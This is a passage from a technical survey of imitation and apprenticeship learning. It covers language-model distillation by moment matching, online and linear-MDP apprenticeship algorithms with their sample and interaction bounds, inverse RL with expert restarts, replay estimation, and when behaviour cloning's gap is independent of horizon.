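1. Run the policies already learned for steps 1 to h − 1, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached at step h.
2. Start with a policy for step h that picks actions uniformly at random.
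3. Find the value function in the class that most favours the expert's actions over the current policy's.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by an amount that grows exponentially with its value, rescale, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the average policy for step h and move on to the next step.

The states at step h depend only on earlier decisions, so they stay fixed while the learner works on that step. Viano and colleagues prove that OVI succeeds whenever its class of value functions contains the expert's. The learner doesn't need to be able to represent the expert's policy, which can be much more complicated than the value function if the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions.

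They tested this on four small control tasks, using an expert network with 64 units per layer and learner networks with 2 to 64. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units but got worse with smaller learners. OVI, in a simplified version with one policy for all steps, did better than both at every size. In a separate synthetic problem, OVI's imitation gap shrank faster than DAgger's, although its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they were at the start.

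Viano and colleagues also found a limit to reward matching. Even in a task of only two steps, a learner that knows the true reward may need a number of interactions proportional to the number of states, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

### Distilling language models

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (Jia, 2024) treats distillation as imitation learning, where the teacher is the expert, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). On-Q matching is practical here because the teacher can compute next-token probabilities for any text the student produces.

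Most earlier methods make the student's token probabilities resemble the teacher's. Jia argues that this is stricter than necessary, since a question can have many good answers. The student instead minimises the sum of an off-Q and an on-Q mismatch:

max over f₁ of E_teacher Σ_t [ f₁(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼student} f₁(s_t, a) ]
+ max over f₂ of E_student Σ_t [ E_{a∼teacher} f₂(s_t, a) − f₂(s_t, a_t) ].

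The first line averages over texts by the teacher and the second over texts by the student. Two auxiliary networks represent f₁ and f₂. Each training round updates these networks for several steps and then takes one policy gradient step on the student. If f₁ and f₂ stay between −1 and 1, neither mismatch can exceed the summed absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. Matching the probabilities therefore also matches the moments, but it penalises differences that have no effect on value.

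Jia distilled a model with 7 billion parameters into one with 3 billion and tested both on following instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers on three of the five test sets. The other two used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Test set | Teacher | Student, fine-tuning only | Best earlier method | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollyEval (GPT-4) | 58.8 | 46.8 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
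| SelfInst (GPT-4) | 56.7 | 40.8 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| VicunaEval (GPT-4) | 46.2 | 34.8 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| S-NI (ROUGE-L) | 36.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 | 38.7 |
| UnNI (ROUGE-L) | 38.5 | 28.6 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

Moment matching came first on every test set, but its lead over the best earlier method was at most 1.5 points. On the first two sets, the lead was no larger than the variation between the three training runs. The student also outscored its teacher on four of the five sets, which moment matching cannot explain, because a perfect match would only equal the teacher's score. The gains were somewhat clearer when Jia distilled T5 models for specific tasks. On StrategyQA, a test of common-sense reasoning, the smallest student answered 58.2 per cent of questions correctly, against 56.3 for the best earlier method and 52.4 for fine-tuning alone.

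In a further comparison, Jia replaced the moment mismatch with each of four standard distances between probability distributions. Moment matching did better than all four, whether the training texts came from the teacher or the student, and it did best with texts from both. It requires extra training steps and extra memory for the auxiliary networks.

A more recent method is closer to the 2004 algorithms. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, fine-tune a language model so that the average features of its continuations match those of the reference text. The features are internal activations of a frozen copy of the model. For each prompt, the model writes several continuations, and each one earns the reward

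2φ(continuation) · [ φ(reference) − average φ of the other continuations ].

The bracket is the expert's features minus the learner's, the same weights as in the projection method, so the method needs no discriminator.

In tests on coding and translation, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning and roughly equalled reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, although it used no checker. It also predicted held-out text better than either. Training used continuations of only 8 tokens, yet the improvement in feature matching grew on longer ones. The practical version adds the usual next-token loss to the objective, so the better predictions can't be attributed to feature matching alone.

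## Learning when the environment is unknown or very large

The guarantees proved from 2004 to 2008 assume that the apprentice knows every transition probability. The projection method and MWAL also solve a complete MDP in every round. The gradient methods of 2016 need neither a model nor a complete MDP solution, but they are guaranteed only to reach a local minimum. Later researchers wanted an apprentice that learns about the environment through practice and still provably performs about as well as the expert. They bound separately how many expert recordings such an apprentice needs and how much it must practice.

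### Demonstrations in place of exploration

An agent can estimate transition probabilities by trying actions and recording what happens. Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm (2002) deliberately visits poorly known states until its model is accurate. Few owners of real machines would accept such exploration, because it can damage the machine. Abbeel and Ng's autonomous helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was exploring its limits. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

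Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a teacher's demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration. Here the learner knows the reward and lacks only the transition probabilities, the reverse of the 2004 problem. The loop works as follows:

1. Record the teacher's runs and estimate the teacher's average return.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the runs recorded so far.
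3. Find a policy that is close to optimal in the estimated model.
4. Run this policy in the real environment several times and record the results.
5. If its average return is close to the teacher's, stop. Otherwise add the new runs to the data and go back to step 2.

Every policy that the loop tries is its best current attempt at the task. The proof that this is enough uses the simulation lemma. Suppose the model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones (in total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences) for a set of familiar state-action pairs. If a policy leaves that set with probability at most η, its returns in the model and in reality differ by at most

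H²εR_max + ηHR_max,

where R_max is the largest reward in one step. With enough demonstrations, the model therefore predicts the teacher's return accurately. The new policy looks at least as good as the teacher in the model. If it does clearly worse in reality, the model must have overrated it, which by the lemma means that the policy often visits unfamiliar pairs. Those visits improve the model, and this can happen only a limited number of times before every pair is familiar.

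The bound on the number of demonstrations is polynomial in the number of states but enormous. For ten states, four actions, ten steps, rewards up to 1 and an allowed loss of 1, it requires about 35 trillion demonstrations at 95 per cent confidence. However, the proof requires only a model that is accurate for at least one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones would be enough.

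### A dead state for unfamiliar actions

When the reward is unknown too, the apprentice can't check its return as in step 5. Syed and Schapire sketched a version of MWAL for this case in which the apprentice never practises. It estimates the transition probabilities from the expert's recordings and keeps them only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. In the model, every other pair leads to a "dead state" with the lowest value on every feature. Because MWAL's weights are non-negative, the dead state is the worst outcome under every permitted reward, so the planner avoids unfamiliar actions.

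With S states and A actions, on the order of S³A/ε³ recordings, ignoring logarithmic factors, keep the additional error proportional to ε. But the method can't use an action in a state where the expert never took it. In the guard example, the best mixture scored 0.636 on both rooms by having the guard stand in a doorway with a view of each. If the expert walks through the doorway but never stops there, the model sends "stop in the doorway" to the dead state, and the apprentice can only match the expert's 0.5. The game value v* in MWAL's guarantee must therefore be the value of the game in the pessimistic model.

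### Online apprenticeship learning

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, dispensed with both the known model and the full planning run. Their algorithm, OAL, learns in episodes of H steps. It works with costs instead of rewards and allows any cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair at each step. Its performance measure is the regret over T episodes:

Reg(T) = max over c of Σ_t [ V_c(π_t) − V_c(π_E) ],

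where V_c(π) is the expected total cost of policy π under the cost function c, and π_t is the policy in episode t. The earlier bounds judged only the final policy. Regret also counts the losses during learning, which matter to a car that learns on a real road.

Each episode has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Working backwards from the last step, estimate the total cost of each action as Q(s, a) = max{0, c(s, a) − b(s, a) + expected cost from the next state onwards}. The bonus b is larger for pairs that the learner has rarely visited.
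3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−ηQ(s, a)) and rescale, where η is a step size.
4. Change the cost of each pair to c(s, a) + η′[d̂(s, a) − d̂_E(s, a)], cut off at 0 and 1. Here η′ is another step size, d̂ is the estimated probability that the learner visits the pair at that step of the episode, and d̂_E is the same estimate for the expert.

Steps 3 and 4 both use mirror descent, which follows the slope of the objective but penalises moving far from the current point. The policy update is multiplicative because its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the cost update is additive because its penalty is the squared distance.

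Suppose the guard is in the corridor before its last move and goes to room 1 with probability 0.9, while the expert does so with probability 0.5. Both moves start with a cost of 0.5. After a cost update with η′ = 0.1, the cost is 0.54 for room 1 and 0.46 for room 2. With η = 1 and no bonus, the next policy update lowers the probability of room 1 from 0.9 to 0.893. MWAL's planner would instead solve the whole MDP and switch entirely to room 2.

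The bonus makes unfamiliar actions look cheap, so the learner tries them. After n visits to a pair at a given step of the episode, it is

b = √( 4H²S ln(3H²SAT/δ′) / max(n, 1) ),

where δ′ is a small failure probability. This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, the opposite of the dead state. It suits a learner that can practise, because a visit either confirms that the action is good or shrinks the bonus.

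With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

√(H⁴S²AT) + √(H³SAT²/N),

where N is the number of expert trajectories. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode, √(H⁴S²A/T) + √(H³SA/N). Practice shrinks only the first term. The rest comes from the difference between the expert and a finite sample of the expert's behaviour, which no amount of practice can remove. The proof is the regret argument behind MWAL, except that both players now use no-regret algorithms and neither plays a best response.

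The constants are again far from practical, so a usable version has to shrink the bonus. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, δ′ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, even a pair that the learner visits in every episode still has a bonus of at least 2.9, while the cost of a step is at most 1. Every estimate in step 2 is then 0, and the policy never changes. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for 10,000 episodes either, since √(H⁴S²AT) is 200,000 and the largest possible regret is 100,000.

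Shani and colleagues explain why OAL needs exploration when the 2005 result did not. The older guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, enough to make the model accurate wherever the expert goes. With fewer, the model can be wrong even there. They ran OAL with and without bonuses on a small MDP, averaging over 400 runs for each number of demonstrations. Bonuses consistently lowered the regret, even when the demonstrations had also been used to initialise the model.

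They also built a version with neural network policies and tested it on simulated control tasks with ten expert trajectories. It did at least as well as GAIL, and cost functions that were linear in the state features did almost as well as neural ones. This is surprising because linear feature matching had failed on some of the harder tasks used to test GAIL in 2016. All the methods in the new test did much better with an optimiser based on mirror descent than with TRPO, which Ho and Ermon had used, so some of the earlier failures may have come from how the policy was optimised rather than from the features.

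### Counting features instead of states

OAL's bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too loose to be useful for a robot whose states are camera images. To avoid this dependence, the learner needs some structure that lets it generalise from visited states to new ones.

*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* restricts the occupancy measure to weighted combinations of a small number of fixed visit patterns. Its variables are the weights on those patterns, whereas LPAL has one variable for every state-action pair. A combination may break the Bellman flow constraints or contain negative visits, so the objective adds a penalty for both to the distance from the expert's feature expectations. Each iteration samples one state-action pair and one state, uses them to estimate the gradient of the objective, and changes the weights slightly. The method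 then sets negative visits to zero and normalises over the actions in each state to get a policy.

The number of iterations depends on the number of patterns, not directly on the number of states. The guarantee compares the result only with the best available combination and multiplies that combination's constraint violations by at least 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, total violations of 0.01 add at least 0.1 to the bound. The method still needs a known model, because each update sums over every state-action pair that can lead to the sampled state, using the probability of reaching that state from each pair.

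A linear MDP makes the environment itself simpler. Each of the k features has its own distribution over next states, ω_i, and

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)ω₁(s′) + … + φ_k(s, a)ω_k(s′).

The learner knows the features but not the distributions. If an action has feature values (0.7, 0.3), the next state comes from ω₁ with probability 0.7 and from ω₂ with probability 0.3. When the cost is linear in the same features, with weights w, the action values of any policy are linear too:

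Q(s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) [ w_i + γ Σ_{s′} ω_i(s′)V(s′) ].

The learner therefore needs only the k numbers in the brackets, however many states there are. However, the features must also determine the probabilities of the next state, a much stronger requirement than in the 2004 algorithms, where they only had to describe the reward. The guard's two attention features measure how well it is watching each room, but they don't determine where it will be next. In a grid where every move has only one possible outcome, a linear MDP needs at least as many features as reachable cells.

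*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) introduced P²IL, an algorithm for linear MDPs that learns the cost and the policy without a known model. In each round, it maximises a single smooth concave function over the cost weights and action values together, then updates the policy multiplicatively, as OAL does. Maximising over both together avoids the instability of training a policy against a separate adversary.

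The guarantee assumes that every policy the algorithm produces explores all directions of the feature space. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ must be at least some β > 0 under each policy. With one feature per state-action pair, this eigenvalue is the share of time spent on the least-visited pair, so a single deterministic policy violates the assumption.

P²IL also returns an explicit cost function. In a grid test, the researchers changed which way each action moved the agent. The imitating policy then failed, but a policy planned with the recovered cost function was optimal. The researchers don't expect such transfer to work in general, because many cost functions can explain the same behaviour.

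*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) removed the condition on β. In its algorithm, ILARL, one player adjusts the cost weights by gradient steps while another learns a policy in an MDP whose costs keep changing. The regret grows as T^(3/4), so the average regret falls as T^(−1/4), and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ interactions. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the paper gives a second algorithm, BRIG, in which one of the players uses a best response. BRIG has regret of order √T and needs only on the order of 1/ε² interactions.

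Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, reached regret of order √T with discounting as well. Bonuses alone can make value estimates grow without limit in a discounted linear MDP. Their remedy is an artificial "heaven" state that pays the maximum reward for ever. In the learner's calculations, an action leads there with a probability that rises with its bonus:

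Q = (1 − p)(r + b + γ · estimated next value) + p · R_max/(1 − γ).

For a very unfamiliar action, p is close to 1, and the fixed maximum replaces the excessively large estimate. Heaven is the opposite of MWAL's dead state. The regret bound holds even if an adversary changes the reward between episodes, so a second player can choose rewards that reveal how the learner differs from the expert.

In 2026, Viano and colleagues dropped the assumption about the dynamics. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only queries to the expert and a class of value functions that contains the expert's. They also proved that the queries are necessary when the value class is the only assumption, because a learner with only recordings needs more of them as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies grows.

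### Recordings and practice compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For OVI, R is the largest possible total reward and C is the number of candidate value functions. If these functions have adjustable parameters, log C is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

| Method | Main assumptions | Expert trajectories | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 loop | Known reward | H⁵S³A/ε³ | H⁷S³A/ε⁵ |
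| MWAL with dead state | Linear reward, signs known | S³A/ε³ | None |
| OAL | Any cost from 0 to 1 | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| P²IL | Linear MDP, all policies explore | k/((1 − γ)²ε²) | k²/(β⁶(1 − γ)⁹ε⁵) steps |
| ILARL | Linear MDP | k/((1 − γ)²ε²) | k³/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴) steps |
| BRIG | Linear MDP, fixed horizon | kH²/ε² | k³H⁴/ε² |
| OVI | Value class contains the expert's; expert answers queries | H⁵R⁴ log C/ε⁴ queries | Same order |

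(For OAL, Viano and colleagues list a smaller number of expert trajectories, H²S/ε². The figure in the table follows from OAL's published theorem.)

The bounds on the number of demonstrations that P²IL and ILARL need have the same form as Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bound, k/((1 − γ)²ε²) up to a logarithm. In these bounds, not knowing the environment therefore adds nothing to the number of demonstrations required, and its whole effect appears in the last column.

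The amount of interaction required varies enormously. The following figures assume ten features, a horizon of ten steps or γ = 0.9, and an allowed error of 1. P²IL's bound is at least 10¹⁷ steps, because the smallest eigenvalue β can't exceed 1/k. ILARL's is 10¹¹ steps, and BRIG's is 10⁷ trajectories of ten steps each. With four actions, OAL needs about 4 million trajectories for ten states, fewer than BRIG, but 4 trillion for 10,000 states, where BRIG's figure stays the same. For ordinary reinforcement learning with ten features and four actions, Moulin and colleagues' bound is about a million steps, which means that much of ILARL's bound came from the method of proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

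### A tree with a million leaves

All the bounds on the number of interactions depend on either a manageable number of states or a compact description of them. An example with neither is a tree in which the agent chooses one of A branches at each of H steps, and every sequence of choices ends at a different leaf. The expert always goes to the same leaf.

A learner that matches reward moments has to plan for a reward that separates it from the expert. In a tree-shaped environment, that reward could be 1 at the expert's leaf and 0 everywhere else. A planner that works by trial and error receives no reward until it happens to reach that leaf, so with A branches at each of H steps, it may have to search about A^H trajectories. With two branches and 20 steps, that is 1,048,576 trajectories. Swamy and colleagues made this argument in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*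 (2023). They found it odd that the standard approach turns imitation into a series of harder problems, since finding the best policy for an arbitrary reward can take far more search than imitating an expert.

The tree doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds, because it has more than A^H states. Its last moves lead to A^H different leaves, so a linear MDP would also need at least A^H features to describe it.

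Generating text has the same structure, with one token chosen at each step. According to Viano and colleagues, an earlier reward-based method for learning to write chains of reasoning has to update its weights over complete responses, which is intractable. OVI uses value functions to update the policy one token at a time, which takes exponentially less computation.

If the recordings include the expert's actions, a learner could solve this tree by copying a single demonstration. The example is therefore an objection to planners that ignore where the expert went, not to imitation in general.

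### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues' reply to the tree is to restart the learner from states that the expert visited. For a fixed reward, the learner can work backwards:

1. Place the learner in a state that the expert reached just before the last step. Try each action and keep the best.
2. Place it in a state from one step earlier. Try each action, and let the policy already learned finish the run.
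3. Continue back to the start.

In the tree, this takes about AH trials instead of A^H, or 40 instead of a million. The full method also has to deal with a reward that changes as the learner improves, but it saves trials for the same reason. The recordings list the good states, so the learner doesn't have to find them.

Training in the expert's states gives a weaker guarantee: the bound is of order εH², the same as for off-Q matching. A learner that solves the full reinforcement learning problem from the ordinary starting states keeps the reward-matching bound of order εH.

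As in the cliff example, a serious mistake at the first step can go almost unnoticed in training, because only one in H random restarts tests that decision. Swamy and colleagues therefore also consider mixing restarts with ordinary starts, which gives the learner practice in the states its own policy reaches. On simulated control tasks, training with restarts was considerably faster than with earlier methods.

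Restarts need a simulator that can be set to any recorded state, and a real car can't be put back into a past traffic situation. Ren, Swamy and colleagues removed this requirement in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their learner always begins at the ordinary start but trains on a mixture of its own transitions and the expert's. In the tree, the expert's transitions connect the root to the rewarded leaf, so a learned value function can pass the reward back along that path before the learner has reached the leaf. The planner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward, not find the best policy. In their control experiments, their method needed much less interaction with the environment than standard inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's 2005 loop had already combined the two kinds of data by adding the learner's failed attempts to the teacher's demonstrations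 when estimating the model.

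## How many demonstrations are needed, and when plain copying is enough

Behavioural cloning needs no planner, features or practice in the environment. In the moment-matching framework of 2021, its performance gap from the expert can grow with H², where H is the horizon, while the gap for reward matching can grow only with H. Those bounds assume a fixed mismatch per step and don't cover how many demonstrations each method needs to make that mismatch small. Cloning sometimes needs fewer.

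Below, a task lasts H steps, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and N is the number of recorded expert runs.

### Two results from 2010

*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) bounds the loss from copying. The apprentice trains one classifier per time step to predict the expert's action from the state. If each classifier is wrong with probability at most ε in the states the expert visits, the apprentice falls short of the expert by at most 2√ε H². The reward doesn't have to be linear in any features, and the apprentice never solves an MDP.

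The square root appears because the expert may randomise. In each state, the expert departs from the apprentice's chosen action with some probability. These probabilities average at most ε, so they can exceed a threshold ε₁ in at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the states. A run meets one of those states with probability at most Hε/ε₁ and loses at most H there, which adds at most (ε/ε₁)H² to the loss. In the remaining states, the expert departs with probability at most ε₁ per step, which adds at most ε₁H² by the same reasoning. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at ε₁ = √ε.

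Syed and Schapire prove a second bound, 4εH³ + Δ, for an expert whose value is within Δ of optimal. Such experts are easier to imitate. For example, suppose an optimal expert tosses a coin to choose between two actions. Any deterministic copy mispredicts half of the expert's choices, but both actions must be optimal because the expert is, so the copy achieves the same value as the expert.

Both bounds are useful only when the classifiers are very accurate. No policy can lose more than H, and 2√ε H² and 4εH³ are each below H only when ε is below 1/(4H²), which is one error in 40,000 for H = 100. At one error in a million, the first bound is 20 and the second is 4 + Δ.

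In the same year, Boularias and Chaib-Draa studied feature matching with few demonstrations in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*. When actions have random outcomes, an average over a few runs can be far from the expert's true feature expectations, and it ignores the known transition probabilities. They instead complete the expert's policy and compute its feature expectations exactly from the flow constraints. The completed policy takes the expert's action in recorded states and the best action under the current reward estimate in all others. This method assumes a known model and a deterministic, near-optimal expert.

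They applied the idea to maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for weights under which the expert beats every other policy by a margin that grows with the number of differing actions. The completed version is no longer convex, so the algorithm finds only a local optimum. For LPAL, the 2008 linear program, they replaced the expert's estimated total on each feature with the highest total that any policy consistent with the recordings could reach.

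The tests used grids where a move succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps. A simple copying rule took a majority vote among the nearest recorded states. The table gives the average reward per step in three of the six settings:

| Grid | Features | Expert | Copying | MMP | MMP, completed | LPAL | LPAL, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.000 | 0.525 | 0.026 | 0.435 |
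| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.012 | 0.525 | 0.040 | 0.443 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

Completing the policy fixed MMP's poor performance in the first two settings, but copying did at least as well in every setting except the first, where the difference is tiny. The grids have no obstacles, so neighbouring cells usually share a best action. This isn't true of two simulated racetracks, where copying did poorly and the completed MMP was nearly optimal. Ordinary MMP also did well on the track with a fixed starting point, where a few runs cover most of the reachable states. LPAL failed on both tracks because it treats higher values of every feature as better, including the feature for hitting obstacles. *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* (Boularias and Chaib-draa, 2013) also describes a way to transfer the expert's actions to similar regions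 that the recordings miss.

### The limits with and without a model

Neither paper established how well the best possible algorithm could do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) did so for tasks with S states where the expert may follow a different rule at every time step.

For a deterministic expert, cloning has an expected gap of order SH²/N. The learner copies the expert's action wherever it has a recording for that state and time step, so it can go wrong only after reaching an unrecorded state. If the expert reaches a state at step t with probability p, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The state therefore adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of meeting an unrecorded state, which is at most about 0.37/N. Summed over S states and H steps, that chance is at most about 0.37SH/N. Meeting an unrecorded state lowers the learner's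 expected return by at most H, so the expected gap is at most about 0.37SH²/N.

No method that relies only on recordings can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a task in which the expert's action always leads to a freshly drawn state, while any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run. Most draws give one common state, and each of the S − 2 rare states has probability 1/(N + 1). About 37 per cent of the rare states are missing from the recordings at any given step, so the learner lands on a missing state with probability of order S/N and has to guess the expert's action. A wrong guess loses all the remaining reward, which is of order H for most of the run, and the learner has H chances to guess wrong.

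Letting the learner query the expert during N practice runs doesn't help here. After a mistake the learner sits in the dead end, where the expert's answers contain no useful information. The most informative thing it can do is follow the expert throughout, which produces N ordinary demonstrations. DAgger and similar methods therefore cannot beat cloning in the worst case. (This is a task without recoverability, so it is consistent with the better bounds for tasks where one mistake costs little.)

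A learner that knows the transition probabilities can see which actions lead to the dead end and avoid them. Rajaraman and colleagues summarise the attainable rates as follows, for a deterministic expert and ignoring constants:

| What the learner has | Best proven gap | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Recordings by query | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Recordings and a model | min(SH^{3/2}/N, H√(S/N)) | SH/N |

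The lower limit in the last row comes from a task where the learner stays in its starting state for the whole run and only the expert's action earns reward. If the demonstrations don't include that state, the learner can't identify the expert's action, even with a model. The two entries in that row differ by a factor of √H. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work closed this gap by showing that H^{3/2}/N is the best possible worst-case rate, even with only three states.

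If the expert randomises, copying the observed action frequencies has an expected gap of order SH² log N/N, regardless of the number of actions. For such experts, the 2020 paper gives no better bound with a model than without one.

### Matching a noisy average

Plain moment matching also uses a model or a simulator, but it doesn't reach the H^{3/2}/N rate. Swamy and colleagues prove that its worst-case gap is of order H/√N, because it treats the recorded averages as exact. The 2004 sample bound has the same dependence on √N.

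The example has two states, s₁ and s₂. At the first step, the expert's action leads to either state with equal probability, and a wrong action can make s₂ more likely. After that, the agent stays where it is and receives a reward of 1 per step in s₁. With 100 recordings, the share of runs that end in s₂ typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. If the recordings show 55 per cent, a learner that matches them has to take the wrong action some of the time, even though no recording contains it. Over 100 steps, this lowers its expected reward by about 5. A clone loses no reward, because the recordings contain the expert's action in both states and the clone copies it.

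In another example, the expert's action always leads to a random state in a large set. A few recordings miss some of those states, so a clone that reaches one has no recorded action to copy. A matching learner takes the expert's usual action there too, because that action may lead back to recorded states.

The table compares the worst-case rates for H = 100, leaving out constants and the number of states. The last column is for replay estimation, a method that combines cloning and matching:

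| Demonstrations | Cloning, H²/N | Matching, H/√N | Replay, min(H^{3/2}/N, H/√N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

H²/N equals H/√N when N = H², so cloning overtakes matching at H² demonstrations, or 10,000 when H = 100. If the number of states S is included, the crossover is at N = SH². Cloning therefore needs more demonstrations to overtake matching on longer tasks.

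These figures describe the hardest task for each method, and the hardest tasks differ. Training both methods and keeping the better result would still fail on a task that starts in either kind of environment with equal probability, because each method does badly in one of them.

### Replay estimation

Replay estimation improves the target before the learner tries to match it. In states where the learner knows the expert's action, it can imitate the expert in a simulator as often as it likes, and the average over many simulated runs has almost no sampling noise. The full method has these steps:

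1. Split the recordings into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
2. Clone a policy from D₁.
3. Construct a "membership oracle", a function M(s, t) between 0 and 1 that is high where the clone probably agrees with the expert.
4. Run the clone many times in the simulator.
5. At each step of each run, multiply the values of M from the start of the run up to that step. This product is the prefix weight.
6. Estimate each of the expert's moments by adding two averages: one over the simulated runs, weighted by the prefix weight, and one over D₂, weighted by 1 minus the prefix weight.
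7. Find a policy that matches these estimates, using any moment-matching algorithm.

The weight depends on the whole path because the clone has to arrive at a state in the same way as the expert, so one doubtful step makes every later step in the run doubtful. The split also matters because if D₂ contained the same runs as D₁, every recorded state would count as known, and the second average would contain nothing about the unknown ones.

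In the two-state example, the clone's simulated runs reach s₂ very nearly half the time, so taking the wrong action no longer improves the learner's match.

The rate improves because the method rarely uses the noisy average. By the argument for cloning, only a fraction q of the expert's runs, of order SH/N, leave the known states. The recorded frequency of an event with probability q has a typical error of √(q/N), compared with about 1/√N for a common event. With q = SH/N, the error is √(SH)/N. Multiplying by up to H steps of reward gives H^{3/2}/N, apart from the dependence on S. With fewer than about SH recordings, most runs leave the known states and the rate is the ordinary H/√N.

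Rajaraman and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, MIMIC-MD, was already based on this reasoning. It copies the expert in every recorded state and matches visit frequencies only on runs that have left those states. Its optimisation problem is generally impractical to solve exactly, because the objective is a polynomial of degree H in the policy's probabilities. The algorithm also needs a list of recorded states, which is of little use when no state repeats exactly.

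The soft oracle extends the method to such tasks. For policies with adjustable parameters, Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of the form

replay gap ≲ (matching bound) × √(cloning bound / H).

At H = 100 and N = 10,000, this is 1 × √(1/100) = 0.1, as in the table. The proof assumes a deterministic expert, a classifier whose parameters the learner can estimate accurately, and few states close to a boundary between two actions.

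In practice, the researchers train several clones from different starting points and lower M where the clones disagree. Of the oracles they tried, the one based on the largest disagreement between any two clones came closest to an ideal oracle that could consult the expert. This version did better than plain matching on simulated walking and hopping tasks with added noise, and it also beat cloning when the researchers perturbed the starting state.

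### Cloning without a penalty for length

The H² in cloning's rate rests on the assumption that the expert may follow an unrelated rule at every time step. Most learned policies are a single neural network used at all of them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this changes the result. They study cloning with the log loss, which chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. Its gap doesn't depend on H at all under the following conditions:

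- The class of policies that the learner searches contains the expert's policy.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, where R doesn't grow with H.
- The logarithm of the number of candidate policies, C, doesn't grow with H. This is typical of policies that share their parameters across time steps.

If the expert is also deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

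8R ln(2C/δ)/N.

The main idea is easier to see when all C candidate policies are deterministic and the learner picks any one that agrees with every recorded action. If a candidate would disagree with the expert somewhere in a run with probability more than q, it matches all N recordings with probability at most (1 − q)^N ≤ e^(−qN). The chance that any such candidate matches them all is therefore at most Ce^(−qN). Setting this bound equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction ln(C/δ)/N of runs. The two policies behave identically until they first disagree, so the gap is at most R ln(C/δ)/N.

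With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the chosen policy disagrees with the expert in at most one run in 1,000, however long the runs are. The older analysis bounded the average error per step by a similar number, then multiplied it by H because the error could occur at each of H steps. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by counting faulty runs instead of faulty steps.

In this simple case, counting mismatched actions works as well as the log loss. The log loss is safer when the optimiser stops short of the best solution, because an optimisation error of ε_opt then adds a term of order Rε_opt to the gap, whereas with mismatch counting it can add RHε_opt. The log loss also handles experts who randomise.

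The result doesn't contradict the 2020 limits, because it depends on each of these conditions. If rewards of up to 1 arrive at every step, R equals H and the gap grows in proportion to H. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, ln C also grows in proportion to H, and the H²/N rate returns.

Randomising experts cost more. The gap is then of order

√(σ² ln(C/δ)/N) + R ln N · ln(C/δ)/N,

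where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its return, and is at most R². With rewards at every step, the first term can be as large as H/√N apart from the class size, which is the rate of plain matching. If no single action can change the expert's expected total by more than a constant, σ² is at most of order H and the term falls to √(H/N). For H = 100 and N = 10,000, these are 1 and 0.1.

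Foster and colleagues show that this slow rate is unavoidable in general, even for randomising experts in small tasks. The 2020 bound for such experts looks better because it covers the expected gap, which averages cases where the copy beats the expert by chance with cases where it does worse. It doesn't guarantee a small loss with high probability.

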